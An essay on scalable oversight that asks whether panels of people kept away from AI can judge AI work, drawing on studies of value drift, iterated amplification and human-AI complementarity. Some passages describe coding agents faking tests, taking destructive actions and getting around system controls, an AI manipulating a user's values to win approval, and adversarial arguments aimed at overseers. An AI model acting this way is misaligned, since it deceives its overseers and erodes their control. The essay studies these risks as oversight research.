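# Can people kept away from AI still judge what AI produces?

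## Why anyone would keep judges away from AI, and what might be lost

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two definitions. The first, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, focuses on the limited human attention developers have for training a system. The second, from Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, focuses on systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs.

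In the simplest arrangement, judges get no AI help. A developer shows people pairs of outputs, asks which is better, and trains the system to produce more of what they preferred. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers might do this because human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, but people may still be able to judge particular cases. Judges also sign off on finished work or approve the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little direction. Their mistakes in either role affect what the system learns or what gets approved. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that once people can no longer evaluate the work properly, training on their feedback can reward output that merely looks good.

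So developers give the judges help from AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the usual steps. A second model can write a critique of the output, and human raters with such critiques have caught more bugs in AI-written code than raters without them. If the judges cannot tell whether the critique is right either, two copies of a model can debate in front of them, each pointing out flaws in the other's case. Debate works only if keeping up a lie is harder than refuting one, and researchers have not yet established when that is true. Fact-checking shows why AI help is attractive. The AI rater that Jain and colleagues built got 87.7% of sentences right, while individual human raters averaged 75.1%. But the judge must then work with an assistant that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a pair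 of studies on oversight methods, puts it.

If AI is better than people at checking facts, the usual reason for still involving people is their values. In the LessWrong post *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, however hard that information is to elicit, and that somebody has to keep checking because values change. A reader called Charlie agreed about the source but argued that an AI good enough at predicting people could predict what a human committee would decide and treat the prediction as feedback, without the committee having to meet. Bridgers replied that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were right.

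### The worry about the overseers, and the panel

All of this assumes that the judges' values stay independent of the system they are judging. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how that assumption can fail. In their toy example, Bob does not want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If the system is rewarded for Bob's approval at each moment, it earns the most in all but the shortest runs by converting him, because he objects once and approves from then on.

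The influence need not be so deliberate. Language models have built-in preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that users who take the output for neutral information may adopt those preferences without knowing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve output quickly, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours confident, skimmable output that wins approval even faster.

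Value drift is a change in what a judge cares about, or how much, that did not come from reasons the judge would endorse. An overseer who approves a thousand AI-written changes and gradually stops minding that nobody has read them has probably drifted. Starting to care more about privacy after reading about a data leak is not drift.

Overseers would have trouble noticing this change in themselves, because they would be checking their values with the same values that had changed. An unexposed panel, whose members do not use AI tools or receive AI advice, is meant to serve as a comparison group. From time to time, the panel and the AI-assisted overseers judge the same cases. The panel's answers form a values baseline, a record of how people weigh concerns without AI influence. If the overseers move steadily away from it, somebody investigates. No standard paper sets out this idea, and its parts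 come from related discussions. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* lists limits on the time people spend with AI as a possible safeguard against manipulation, and Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, has warned that AI could corrupt human values.

Research on ratings gives some idea of what a stable reference can do. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and may reject both. Across fourteen pairs of models that never changed, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, which made the models look as if they were getting worse. The shift was common to nearly all the models, so Chen and colleagues could estimate it from votes on other unchanged models. Subtracting that estimate removed most of the trend.

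Unlike the frozen models they used as a reference, the people on a panel read the news and talk to colleagues, and some of what they read and hear will have come from AI. This secondhand exposure is already measurable in language. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies that found vocabulary typical of language models in academic writing and even in podcasts, and they question whether an AI-free human baseline still exists to sample. There is a similar hint in the Chatbot Arena votes, where people who arrived in 2024 were harsher on the same models, from their first recorded vote, than people who had arrived in 2023. Many of the 2024 arrivals had presumably used AI elsewhere, so the result does not show that standards spread to non-users, but it does show that people new to a task don't necessarily judge by an older standard.

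A gap between the two groups also would not settle whose values should prevail. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each one either allowed influence that seemed objectionable or was so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing. Serving only the original preferences can also be harmful, since a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the outset might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues were writing about training objectives, but if the point carries over to a panel, it is a reason to treat disagreement as a warning and to be wary of giving the panel a veto.

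### A software change the panel cannot read

Suppose a coding agent has rewritten the part of a hospital's software that controls who can open patient records, changing hundreds of files. Engineers who work with coding agents every day have approved the change. The hospital now asks an unexposed panel, whose members have never used a coding agent, whether it should go live.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI writes anything that experts could not understand.

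The panel would have to know how AI-written work goes wrong. The same authors list incomplete implementations, faked tests, destructive actions, attempts to get around system controls, and misunderstandings of what the user wanted. A panel member who has only reviewed the work of human colleagues may take a full set of passed tests as good evidence that the permissions work. Someone who knows coding agents has reason to ask whether the agent built the feature or just found a way to pass the tests. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, and rejection without comprehension seems no better. The panel might turn the change down just because editing hundreds of files at once looks reckless. If it rejects what the engineers approved, the hospital cannot tell whether the engineers have stopped caring enough about privacy or the panel has misread the change.

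Engineers do not necessarily understand AI work just because they use the tools. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits to barely looking at raw code anymore. An exposed judge, meaning one who regularly uses AI tools or works with AI assistance, has had the chance to learn how AI work fails, but may not have learned it or may no longer look at the work closely.

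### Knowledge, familiarity and values

The hospital example mixes three things that a judge may have or lack. Subject knowledge is knowledge of the field the work belongs to, such as how access permissions work and what happens to patients when their records leak. Familiarity is knowledge of how AI outputs typically look and go wrong, which people gain by using or studying them. Values are what the judge cares about, and how much. A security engineer who retired before coding agents existed has plenty of subject knowledge and no familiarity, while a teenager who talks to chatbots all day may be the reverse.

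Google DeepMind's paper mentions a 2024 experiment by Rein in which language models debated about code in front of human judges with no coding experience. The findings were mostly negative. This result shouldn't count against panels of people kept away from AI, because the judges lacked subject knowledge, which such a panel could have. It could recruit experienced programmers who never took up AI tools, for as long as such people exist.

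How much a judge needs to know depends on the job. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of oversight. This generally requires understanding a system's inputs and outputs, its components and their interactions, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question the people responsible for AI-written research, who would have to explain its design and behaviour in depth and without AI help. They would not have to explain the inner workings of the underlying model beyond what the industry understands. A judgment is informed, then, if it rests on an accurate grasp of what an output does, how it can fail and what would follow from it. Meeting that standard for hundreds of files is demanding, but it does not require a theory of deep learning.

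A simple model helps to keep the possible errors apart. Treat a verdict as a set of weights applied to perceived facts. The judge forms a view of what approving the change would bring, perhaps faster access for doctors and some risk of a leak, gives each consequence a weight according to how much it matters, and adds up the results:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is the judge's estimate of one consequence, and each w is the weight the judge gives it, positive for benefits and negative for harms. The judge approves if V is above zero. The weights are the judge's values, and subject knowledge and familiarity affect the estimates.

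A judge can misjudge a risk or give it the wrong weight, and the verdict alone does not show which. Two people who care equally about privacy will disagree if one of them has missed a hole in the permissions. An overseer who sees the risk of a leak clearly but has come to care less about it may approve the change, and so may a panel member who cares a great deal but underestimates the risk. Comparing their verdicts would not reveal that the overseer's values had drifted.

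Chen and colleagues face the same ambiguity in their data. In their account, a voter rejects both answers when the perceived quality of the better one falls below a threshold. Rejections of an unchanged pair can therefore rise because the threshold went up, or because voters look harder and notice flaws they used to miss. They count both as becoming pickier, which is reasonable if the aim is to correct a leaderboard. It would not work for a panel meant to track values, because closer scrutiny changes the facts people perceive rather than their values.

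The wish to separate facts from values is much older than today's AI. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a 1992 article in the journal *Psychological Science*, attributes wasted knowledge and unnecessary disputes in social policy to a failure to separate the two. Irving and Askell are less hopeful about a clean split, at least inside a machine learning model, because values are entangled with many facts, and a person who says that one outcome is better than another is reporting on both. The weighted sum also has gaps, since nobody can give weight to a consequence they never thought of, and a new fact is sometimes a good reason to change a weight.

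### Four answers and what they depend on

Few writers have addressed the panel directly, so anyone comparing the options has to piece them together from work on related problems. The strictest option is to keep the judges isolated and accept some ignorance in exchange for a reference that AI has not influenced. The opposite is to require experience of AI, on the grounds that a judge who cannot see how the work fails is of little use, whatever their values. A compromise is to divide the question, so that unexposed people say how much each concern matters and experienced people say what the system does. Another is limited exposure, which restricts the task, form, order or time of the panel's contact with AI in the hope that its members learn enough without their values shifting.

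Whether to keep judges away from AI depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is whether experience with AI makes people better judges of its output. If it does not, little is lost by isolating judges. The second is whether using AI causes deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after relying on a tool. If it does, the hospital's engineers may be losing some of the knowledge that made them worth asking, and experts who can still do the work by hand will become harder to recruit. The third is whether using AI changes what people value. If it does not, an unexposed panel has no such change to detect, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on more careful review.

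## The case for isolation

The case for keeping judges away from AI begins with the concern that anyone's judgment may fail in unfamiliar situations. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, and a determined search can find adversarial examples, which look harmless but make the system go badly wrong. In 2018 Wei Dai argued that human values probably have the same weakness. People develop their sense of right and wrong in a fairly narrow range of situations, and outside that range their moral judgments may be close to random. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the idea, quotes a description of humans as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed its safety tests on only a very narrow range of inputs.

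Even an AI that sincerely tries to help might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. It might offer them pleasures like social media or video games, but much harder to resist. If they ask it to find out what they would like most, it could find an adversarial example for their values. If they ask for help with a moral question, it could produce an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

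Dai also expected some AI systems to change people's values on purpose, because many owners with competing interests would find that useful. Training an AI to persuade is straightforward, since the trainer can check whether the target has accepted the new values. It is much harder to train one to protect people, because nobody knows how to tell manipulation from useful information.

This supports an argument for an unexposed panel, although Dai did not make it. If neither the judges nor their assistants can recognise a corrupting argument, the safest judges are those who never hear it. Dai did consider the extreme version, cutting off all outside contact, even with other people, since they might be repeating what an AI told them. Dai objected that this would badly stunt a person's moral development.

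### A safe place to think

Dai proposed relying on idealized humans. One example is a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as a particular person does, living in a familiar and supportive virtual world. It would have other people for company, and no powerful outsider could reach it. Ultimately, an AI would answer to a group of such people.

Running them would take too much computing power, so Dai suggested a hybrid. The AI's final goal would refer to what the idealized humans would conclude after full reflection, and designers would add a hint that learning from real people is a good way to pursue that goal for now. If the real people's values later went bad, a sufficiently capable AI could stop relying on them and work out for itself what the idealized humans would conclude. An unexposed panel would be a similar idea that needs far fewer resources, with living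 people in ordinary surroundings as the fallback.

A researcher replying to Dai said they would often trust real people in a situation more than idealized people who have to reason about it from afar. Another participant answered that idealized humans can choose any experience they think would improve their views. The researcher accepted this. The plan was for idealized humans to have potentially corrupting experiences only once they were ready, and the researcher had assumed they were meant to avoid them altogether. Members of a panel that forbids all contact with AI can't choose to have experiences that involve it.

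### Showing the judge less

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, worked on limiting what reaches the judge. In his method, iterated distillation and amplification, a person called the overseer answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants. Developers train a new model to answer as the overseer and assistants did together, and that model becomes the assistant in the next round. The team should grow more capable with each round while still doing what the overseer would want. But if the overseer's judgment goes wrong, the fault can spread through the whole system.

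In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses "attack" to mean any sequence of messages that makes a cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Adding more copies of the same judge does not help, because an argument that convinces one will convince them all.

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, found two kinds of overseer in Christiano's writing. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day for a task, reads as much of the material as time allows, and can look at whatever the assistants send back. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes anything else on to other copies unread.

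The set of possible inputs is very small. Christiano feels fairly safe with a hundred million (10⁸) and unsafe with 10³⁰. By Saunders's conversion, 10⁸ inputs allow about ten words of typical English or six pixels of a greyscale image, and 10³⁰ allow 38 words or 24 pixels. A misleading philosophical argument would be hard to fit into ten words.

People could also test a set of the smaller size. Someone who writes a query every thirty seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. Christiano suspects that a little deliberate searching would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. On those figures, a small team could do the equivalent of checking a hundred million random queries.

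His reasoning about why small pieces are safe relies on a measure of complexity. Imagine asking a well-meaning person to make up queries at random, and let μ(Q) be the probability that they come up with query Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Rarer and more elaborate queries have higher complexity. The simplest successful attack on a single judge has complexity k_A. If the team can break any question into pieces with complexity of at most k₀, and k₀ is lower than k_A, then no judge sees a successful attack, however elaborate the original question was.

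This works only if the pieces are simpler than the whole question, which depends on how much each piece reveals about it. The query "When did it happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. When each question splits into sixteen pieces, a piece counts as simpler if nobody who sees it has more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. Christiano expects researchers to find a better definition of complexity.

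In the hospital example, a low-bandwidth judge would never read the coding agent's explanation of why its rewrite is an improvement. The judge might see only the question "May a ward clerk open another ward's records?" In Christiano's scheme, other overseers who see just as little choose that question.

### What the judge can no longer do

Christiano and Saunders both admit that this has a drawback. They illustrate it with translation, an example Christiano credits to Dai. Suppose the task is to translate a long French sentence containing the word *avocat*, which can mean a lawyer or an avocado.

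A high-bandwidth overseer who knows French reads the whole sentence, sees from the context which meaning is right, and writes the translation, even if they can't explain how. Much of a translator's knowledge is implicit, and they can use it only by looking at the sentence. But reading the text also exposes the overseer to anything in it designed to corrupt its reader.

No low-bandwidth overseer reads the whole sentence. One gets a few words around *avocat*, and the clue to its meaning may be in a part that went to another. The overseers can ask each other short questions and consult a dictionary, but they can no longer rely on a fluent reader's sense of the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that the translation will get worse, and writes that after enough rounds the result may be an agent that knows no French and can only recommend a dictionary.

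Saunders illustrates the loss with a thought experiment. Because the possible inputs are finite in number, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that many copies of this table could do a task together should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. Saunders concludes that the AI would no longer be learning to reason from humans, who would instead have to work out explicitly how to reason so that the AI could learn from that.

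Christiano replies that the system can get missing skills from outside, for instance from human translators, if it learns to use them safely. He also thinks explicit reasoning can go further than people expect. He tried a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. They back up each claim with simpler ones until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at it. After three rounds he believed an honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's post objected that this works only for differences people can put into words. Most people can tell two similar-looking acquaintances apart in photographs without being able to say how.

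The comparison with faces is more worrying for a panel that is supposed to record values. Dai argued that knowing how to be helpful, and how to weigh a user's wishes against the user's morals, may be implicit in the same way as knowing French. If so, people can apply that knowledge fully only when they consider a request as a whole. Panel members might approve thirty individually reasonable permissions, then be appalled to learn that the permissions together let a contractor reconstruct any patient's medical history. Their objection would express their values, but a record of the thirty separate answers would omit it.

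### Whether anyone would use it

Christiano wants safe AI to be roughly as capable and efficient as the unsafe alternatives, because developers under pressure will otherwise choose those. In later discussion of his approach, one researcher thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to meet that standard. The researcher preferred to filter out manipulative inputs, and expected the human to drop out of the process fairly early anyway, once the model had learned to split up tasks itself. Dai recalled that Christiano had last put the odds between the two kinds of overseer at about even, and asked whether he agreed with the researcher.

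Other participants had looked for ways around the problem. One argued that explicit reasoning by a large group might beat individual intuition if the budget was big enough, and that the approach was in serious trouble if it could not. Dai suggested using a high-bandwidth system just once, to design the low-bandwidth overseer. Someone else pointed out that if the first system had already encountered an attack, it could build the attack into the overseer's design, and the people checking that design might fall for it too. The reply was that the first system could be smaller. A network of 10²⁰ overseers might be very likely to contain a corrupted one, while 10¹⁵ might be safe and still enough for the job, though nobody in the exchange had evidence for either number.

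This objection mostly doesn't apply to a panel. Christiano's overseer has to help produce an AI that can compete with others, so whatever the overseer cannot do may limit the product. The hospital's panel only has to judge a sample of cases now and then, so it can be slow and expensive without holding anything else up. But it still has to judge them well, and taking more time doesn't restore the knowledge that low-bandwidth judges lose.

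### Exposure goes one way

Another argument for isolation is that a judge who has never used AI can start later, but one who has used it for years cannot undo that experience. None of these writers makes this argument about a panel, though parts of it came up in responses to Dai. One reader took Dai to be saying that AI should help people find out what they care about before anyone makes drastic, irreversible changes, especially changes that would prevent them from finding out. Another reader argued that as people and AI systems come to depend on each other, it will get harder to work out what people would have valued if AI had not existed.

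Suppose the hospital recruits thirty panel members and keeps them all unexposed. If it later decides this was a mistake, it has lost time and received some badly informed verdicts, but it can still train the members. It could also give coding agents to fifteen of them and see whether the two halves begin to disagree. If all thirty use coding agents from the start and the worry about values turns out to be justified, the hospital has no comparison group and no record of what its members used to think.

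The hospital could still recruit replacements, at least while some people do not use AI. So a society's loss of unexposed people is harder to reverse than the exposure of any one judge. This is a reason to keep some people unexposed, but not to keep everyone who judges AI unexposed.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. If an uninformed panel lets a faulty change through and patient records leak, nobody can make them private again. Many irreversible experiences also make people better judges. Someone who has cared for a dying parent will never see hospital rules the same way again, and few would say the experience corrupted their values. The argument is therefore persuasive only if using AI might change people for the worse in ways they would not notice.

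### Ordinary people as idealized judges

Even if isolation works, a person who has not used AI is still very different from the idealized humans Dai had in mind, who live in safe surroundings and meet unfamiliar things when they are ready. Panel members are exposed to advertising, political campaigns, and whatever AI influence reaches them secondhand. The hospital then shows them the kind of unfamiliar case that human values may not be able to handle.

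One of Dai's own examples shows how little isolation helps with such cases. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Dai argued that gut instincts come from too narrow a range of experience to be trustworthy here, which applies just as much to the instincts of people who have never used AI.

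People's values can also be corrupted without AI. When a researcher suggested that people can use explicit reasoning to notice when their intuitions are failing, Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition check each other, but named Nazism and cults as possible cases where the check had failed. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that undermines them. People who avoid AI have the same evolutionary history as everyone else, so their isolation is not evidence that their values are better.

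Christiano's judge is even further from a typical panel member. When he estimates how hard it would be to find an attack, he imagines "a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher" who has been briefed on every known issue. Saunders adds that dividing up tasks safely requires an understanding of AI safety. An overseer deciding what a user wants done might first ask what the user's values are, then which action is best according to those values. The AI would then optimise for its own approximate model of the user's values, which could be wrong. Because the two questions look sensible, a judge who knew nothing about AI would have little reason to suspect a problem.

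## The case that judges need experience of AI

Most of the reasons judges need experience of AI come from people who check its output, though they were not thinking about a panel kept away from AI.

### Polished work that is wrong

Reviewers of human work use presentation as a shortcut for judging content. If a colleague's report is fluent, tidy and confident, they can reasonably guess that the colleague took care over the content too, because people who don't check their facts rarely bother with presentation. But a language model writes fluently whether or not the content is right, and a judge who has only reviewed people's work has had no reason to stop relying on the shortcut.

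The way a result is presented can falsely reassure even expert readers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the program, 290 theorems came with such code, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw the code attached could easily assume it did.

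AI systems can also combine advanced skill with elementary mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. On one problem, set in four-dimensional spacetime, two of the weaker agents took formulas from a highly specialised paper on a closely related problem and used them unchanged, although the formulas hold only in five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues remark that some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to a human expert. A physicist with no experience of AI could therefore have caught this one, provided they thought to check something so basic in otherwise sophisticated work.

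There is broader evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions from tasks such as spotting deception, unsafe plans and factual errors. Groups of three people, voting without AI help, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. But the people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while Sonnet was right and the people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Errors also overlapped less between people and a model (a correlation of 0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

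None of this proves that polish is what misleads people, or that experience with AI prevents it. The human raters worked without AI help, but they came from a pool that specialises in AI tasks, so they were already familiar with AI. There is some direct evidence that frequent chatbot users are better at recognising AI-written text, though that doesn't mean they can tell whether the text is right.

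### Jobs nobody did before AI

An unexposed panel could at least recruit retired security engineers to judge the hospital's permissions, but some work has no retired experts to recruit. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI set around 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that they solved the problem within 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work full-time in about 440 years.

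Nobody can read all of that, so a supervisor has to decide which parts to look at. The most similar human experience is probably running a very large organisation. Some of what managers learn there would still apply, such as that reports tend to get rosier as they move up the hierarchy. Other habits could be dangerous. A manager can usually assume that 10,000 employees won't all misread an instruction in the same way at once, but this is quite possible with copies of one model. Christiano saw no protection in adding more copies of the same judge for the same reason. People learn which habits to keep by supervising agents, which they couldn't do before the agents existed.

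This is a good argument about supervisors, but it applies to less of a panel's work. A panel that judges a finished product may not need to know how the agents divided up the work, just as a restaurant critic need not know how to run a kitchen. But if the hospital asks whether its agents should be allowed to work overnight unsupervised, the panel has to judge the process itself, and it could only reason by analogy with night shifts.

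### When nobody can check the work alone

Some AI output is beyond any unaided judge because there is too much of it or it draws on more knowledge than one person has. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. If judges need AI help to check such work, a panel that refuses the help cannot check it.

Jain and colleagues make the most developed case for such help. They aim for what they call complementarity, where people and AI together judge better than either does alone. They tested two methods, dividing the cases between people and AI according to which is more likely to be right, and giving the human raters an AI assistant. They tried both on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, which raters had to mark as accurate or not.

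The AI rater rated each sentence 50 times. Each time, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

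They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work to see which would help on those 280 difficult sentences. Most versions didn't help significantly. The one that did showed raters the search results and selected quotations but withheld the AI's reasoning and verdict. On sentences the AI had got right, these raters scored 79.3%, against 71.3% for people working alone. On sentences it had got wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, so the help did no detectable harm. When Jain and colleagues put votes from raters with this kind of help into the divided system, its overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

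Raters who saw everything, including the reasoning and the verdict, did even better when the AI was right, scoring 84% to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score had a similar effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also warns of this over-reliance, saying that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may simply defer to it. Showing raters two opposing cases avoided the problem but didn't help them when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that some raters ignored the long texts.

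When the same pool of raters returned with more experience of the task, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them significantly, and they did worse with the full package, including verdicts and confidence scores, than with no help. The improvement supports the view that people learn to judge AI output by judging it. It doesn't show that they need to use AI to learn, because some of the pool had worked with the assistant and some without, and nobody separated the two effects.

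Shi and colleagues, whose team included Jain, later tried AI help on their wider set of safety tasks, with less success. In one version, raters chose among up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. Their overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another version, Gemini broke the question into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, raters working alone were right 89.7% of the time, and those with help 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the version. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, but the drop in accuracy on the assistant's own mistakes was large in both versions.

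If AI help makes judges repeat the AI's mistakes, they contribute less of the independent judgment they were consulted for. The results therefore weaken the case for requiring every judge to work with AI assistance, but not the more modest claim that judges should know how AI goes wrong. They also suggest that judges should know how easily an assistant's answer can replace their own.

### When the answer key is wrong

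A judge can also err by rejecting good work. For TheoPhysEval, experts supplied 50 problems with solutions, and a typical problem would have taken a world expert up to a day or so without AI. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them when it could search the web, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these, all of the disputed answers proved right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

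When an expert and an AI disagree, which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how reliable each is. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, the AI is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then only the AI is right on 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of problems, and only the expert is right on 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the AI about five times in six. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, those figures would be 6% and 36%, and it would be the AI only one time in seven. A judge who last looked at AI when it was right 60% of the time would side with the expert, and would usually be mistaken now that it is right 98% of the time.

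An unexposed panel is especially prone to this error, because its members have little reason to update an old impression. But a one-page briefing that gave the 98% figure could correct it without their having to use AI. And the people who settled the disputed answers did so by reworking the physics, which required subject knowledge. A judge who knows that the AI is usually right can tell when to look again, but one who accepts its answer without doing so is over-relying on it.

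### Mill's competent judges

The idea that only people who have experienced both of two things can compare them is much older than AI. John Stuart Mill applied it to pleasure in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of his *Utilitarianism*. He argued that one pleasure is better than another, even when there isn't more of it, if nearly everyone who has experienced both decidedly prefers it, leaving aside any sense that they ought to. *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* quotes the passage in which Mill goes with the majority if those "competently acquainted with both" disagree.

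Mill devised his test for pleasures, and it takes some stretching to apply it to a hospital. But if the question is whether staff are better off with software written by agents or by colleagues, it seems fair to ask people who have lived with both. That would exclude members of an unexposed panel, who know only one side, and also young engineers who have never worked without agents. The test is less suited to questions of fact, such as whether the new permissions leak records, because a judge's preference between two ways of working has no bearing on the answer.

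An obvious difficulty is that experienced people often choose what Mill would call the lower pleasure. Hales, in a philosophical essay on beer, mentions drinkers who would choose a can of Budweiser over a strong Belgian-style ale. One reply is that they are not competent judges, because they have never learned to appreciate the ale. This reply doesn't cover people who once loved the higher pleasures and later sank into idleness. Mill called the capacity for the higher pleasures "a very tender plant, easily killed", and replied that such people lose it before they give those pleasures up.

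If, as this reply implies, people can lose the capacity to appreciate one of the alternatives, then having tried both is not enough to make someone a good judge. An engineer might review code line by line for twenty years, spend three years working with coding agents, and then find line-by-line review pointless. She may have discovered that it catches very little, or she may have lost the patience for it, along with some of her concern for what it used to catch. Her experience of both ways of working and her preference for one don't show which of these happened.

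The weighted sum from the hospital example makes the difficulty more exact. If experience changes her estimates from f to f′ and her weights from w to w′, her verdict changes by

V′ − V = Σ w(f′ − f) + Σ (w′ − w)f′

The first sum comes from what she has learned about consequences. The second comes from caring about them differently, which may be value drift or a change she has good reasons for. Say she values faster access for doctors at 5 points. Before using agents, she puts the expected harm from leaks at 8, with a weight of −1, so her total is 5 − 8 = −3 and she rejects the change. Three years later, she puts the harm at 6 because she has seen that agents are more careful with permissions than she feared, and her weight has changed to −0.5. Her total is now 5 − (0.5 × 6) = 2, so she approves the change.

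The better estimate accounts for two points of the five-point difference, and the lower weight she gives a leak accounts for the other three. With her old weight she would have reached 5 − 6 = −1 and still said no. Her colleagues see only that an experienced engineer has changed her mind, so they are likely to credit experience with the whole reversal. Philosophers call some experiences, such as becoming a parent, transformative because they change what people want as well as what they know. Whether years of working with AI do the same is an open question. The hospital could protect itself to some extent by asking its engineers, before the agents arrive, to write down how much they mind a leak.

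### Where a proof checker takes over

A judge needs no experience of AI to tell whether a proof written in Lean is valid, because the program checks it, regardless of who wrote the accompanying paper or how well it reads. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on an earlier set of OpenAI results, explained that this removes the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem and decide whether the result matters.

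OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows how much checking can be left for people even when a computer can verify a proof. The theory underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, and a committee of five experts agreed to check the result before its release. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By November 25, they had finished. They wrote that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, so the hard part was making sure that the theorem proved was the one announced.

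The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was a little too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. To do this they needed a deep understanding of what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, which a physicist who had never used a chatbot could have. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, which they could only have known from the literature.

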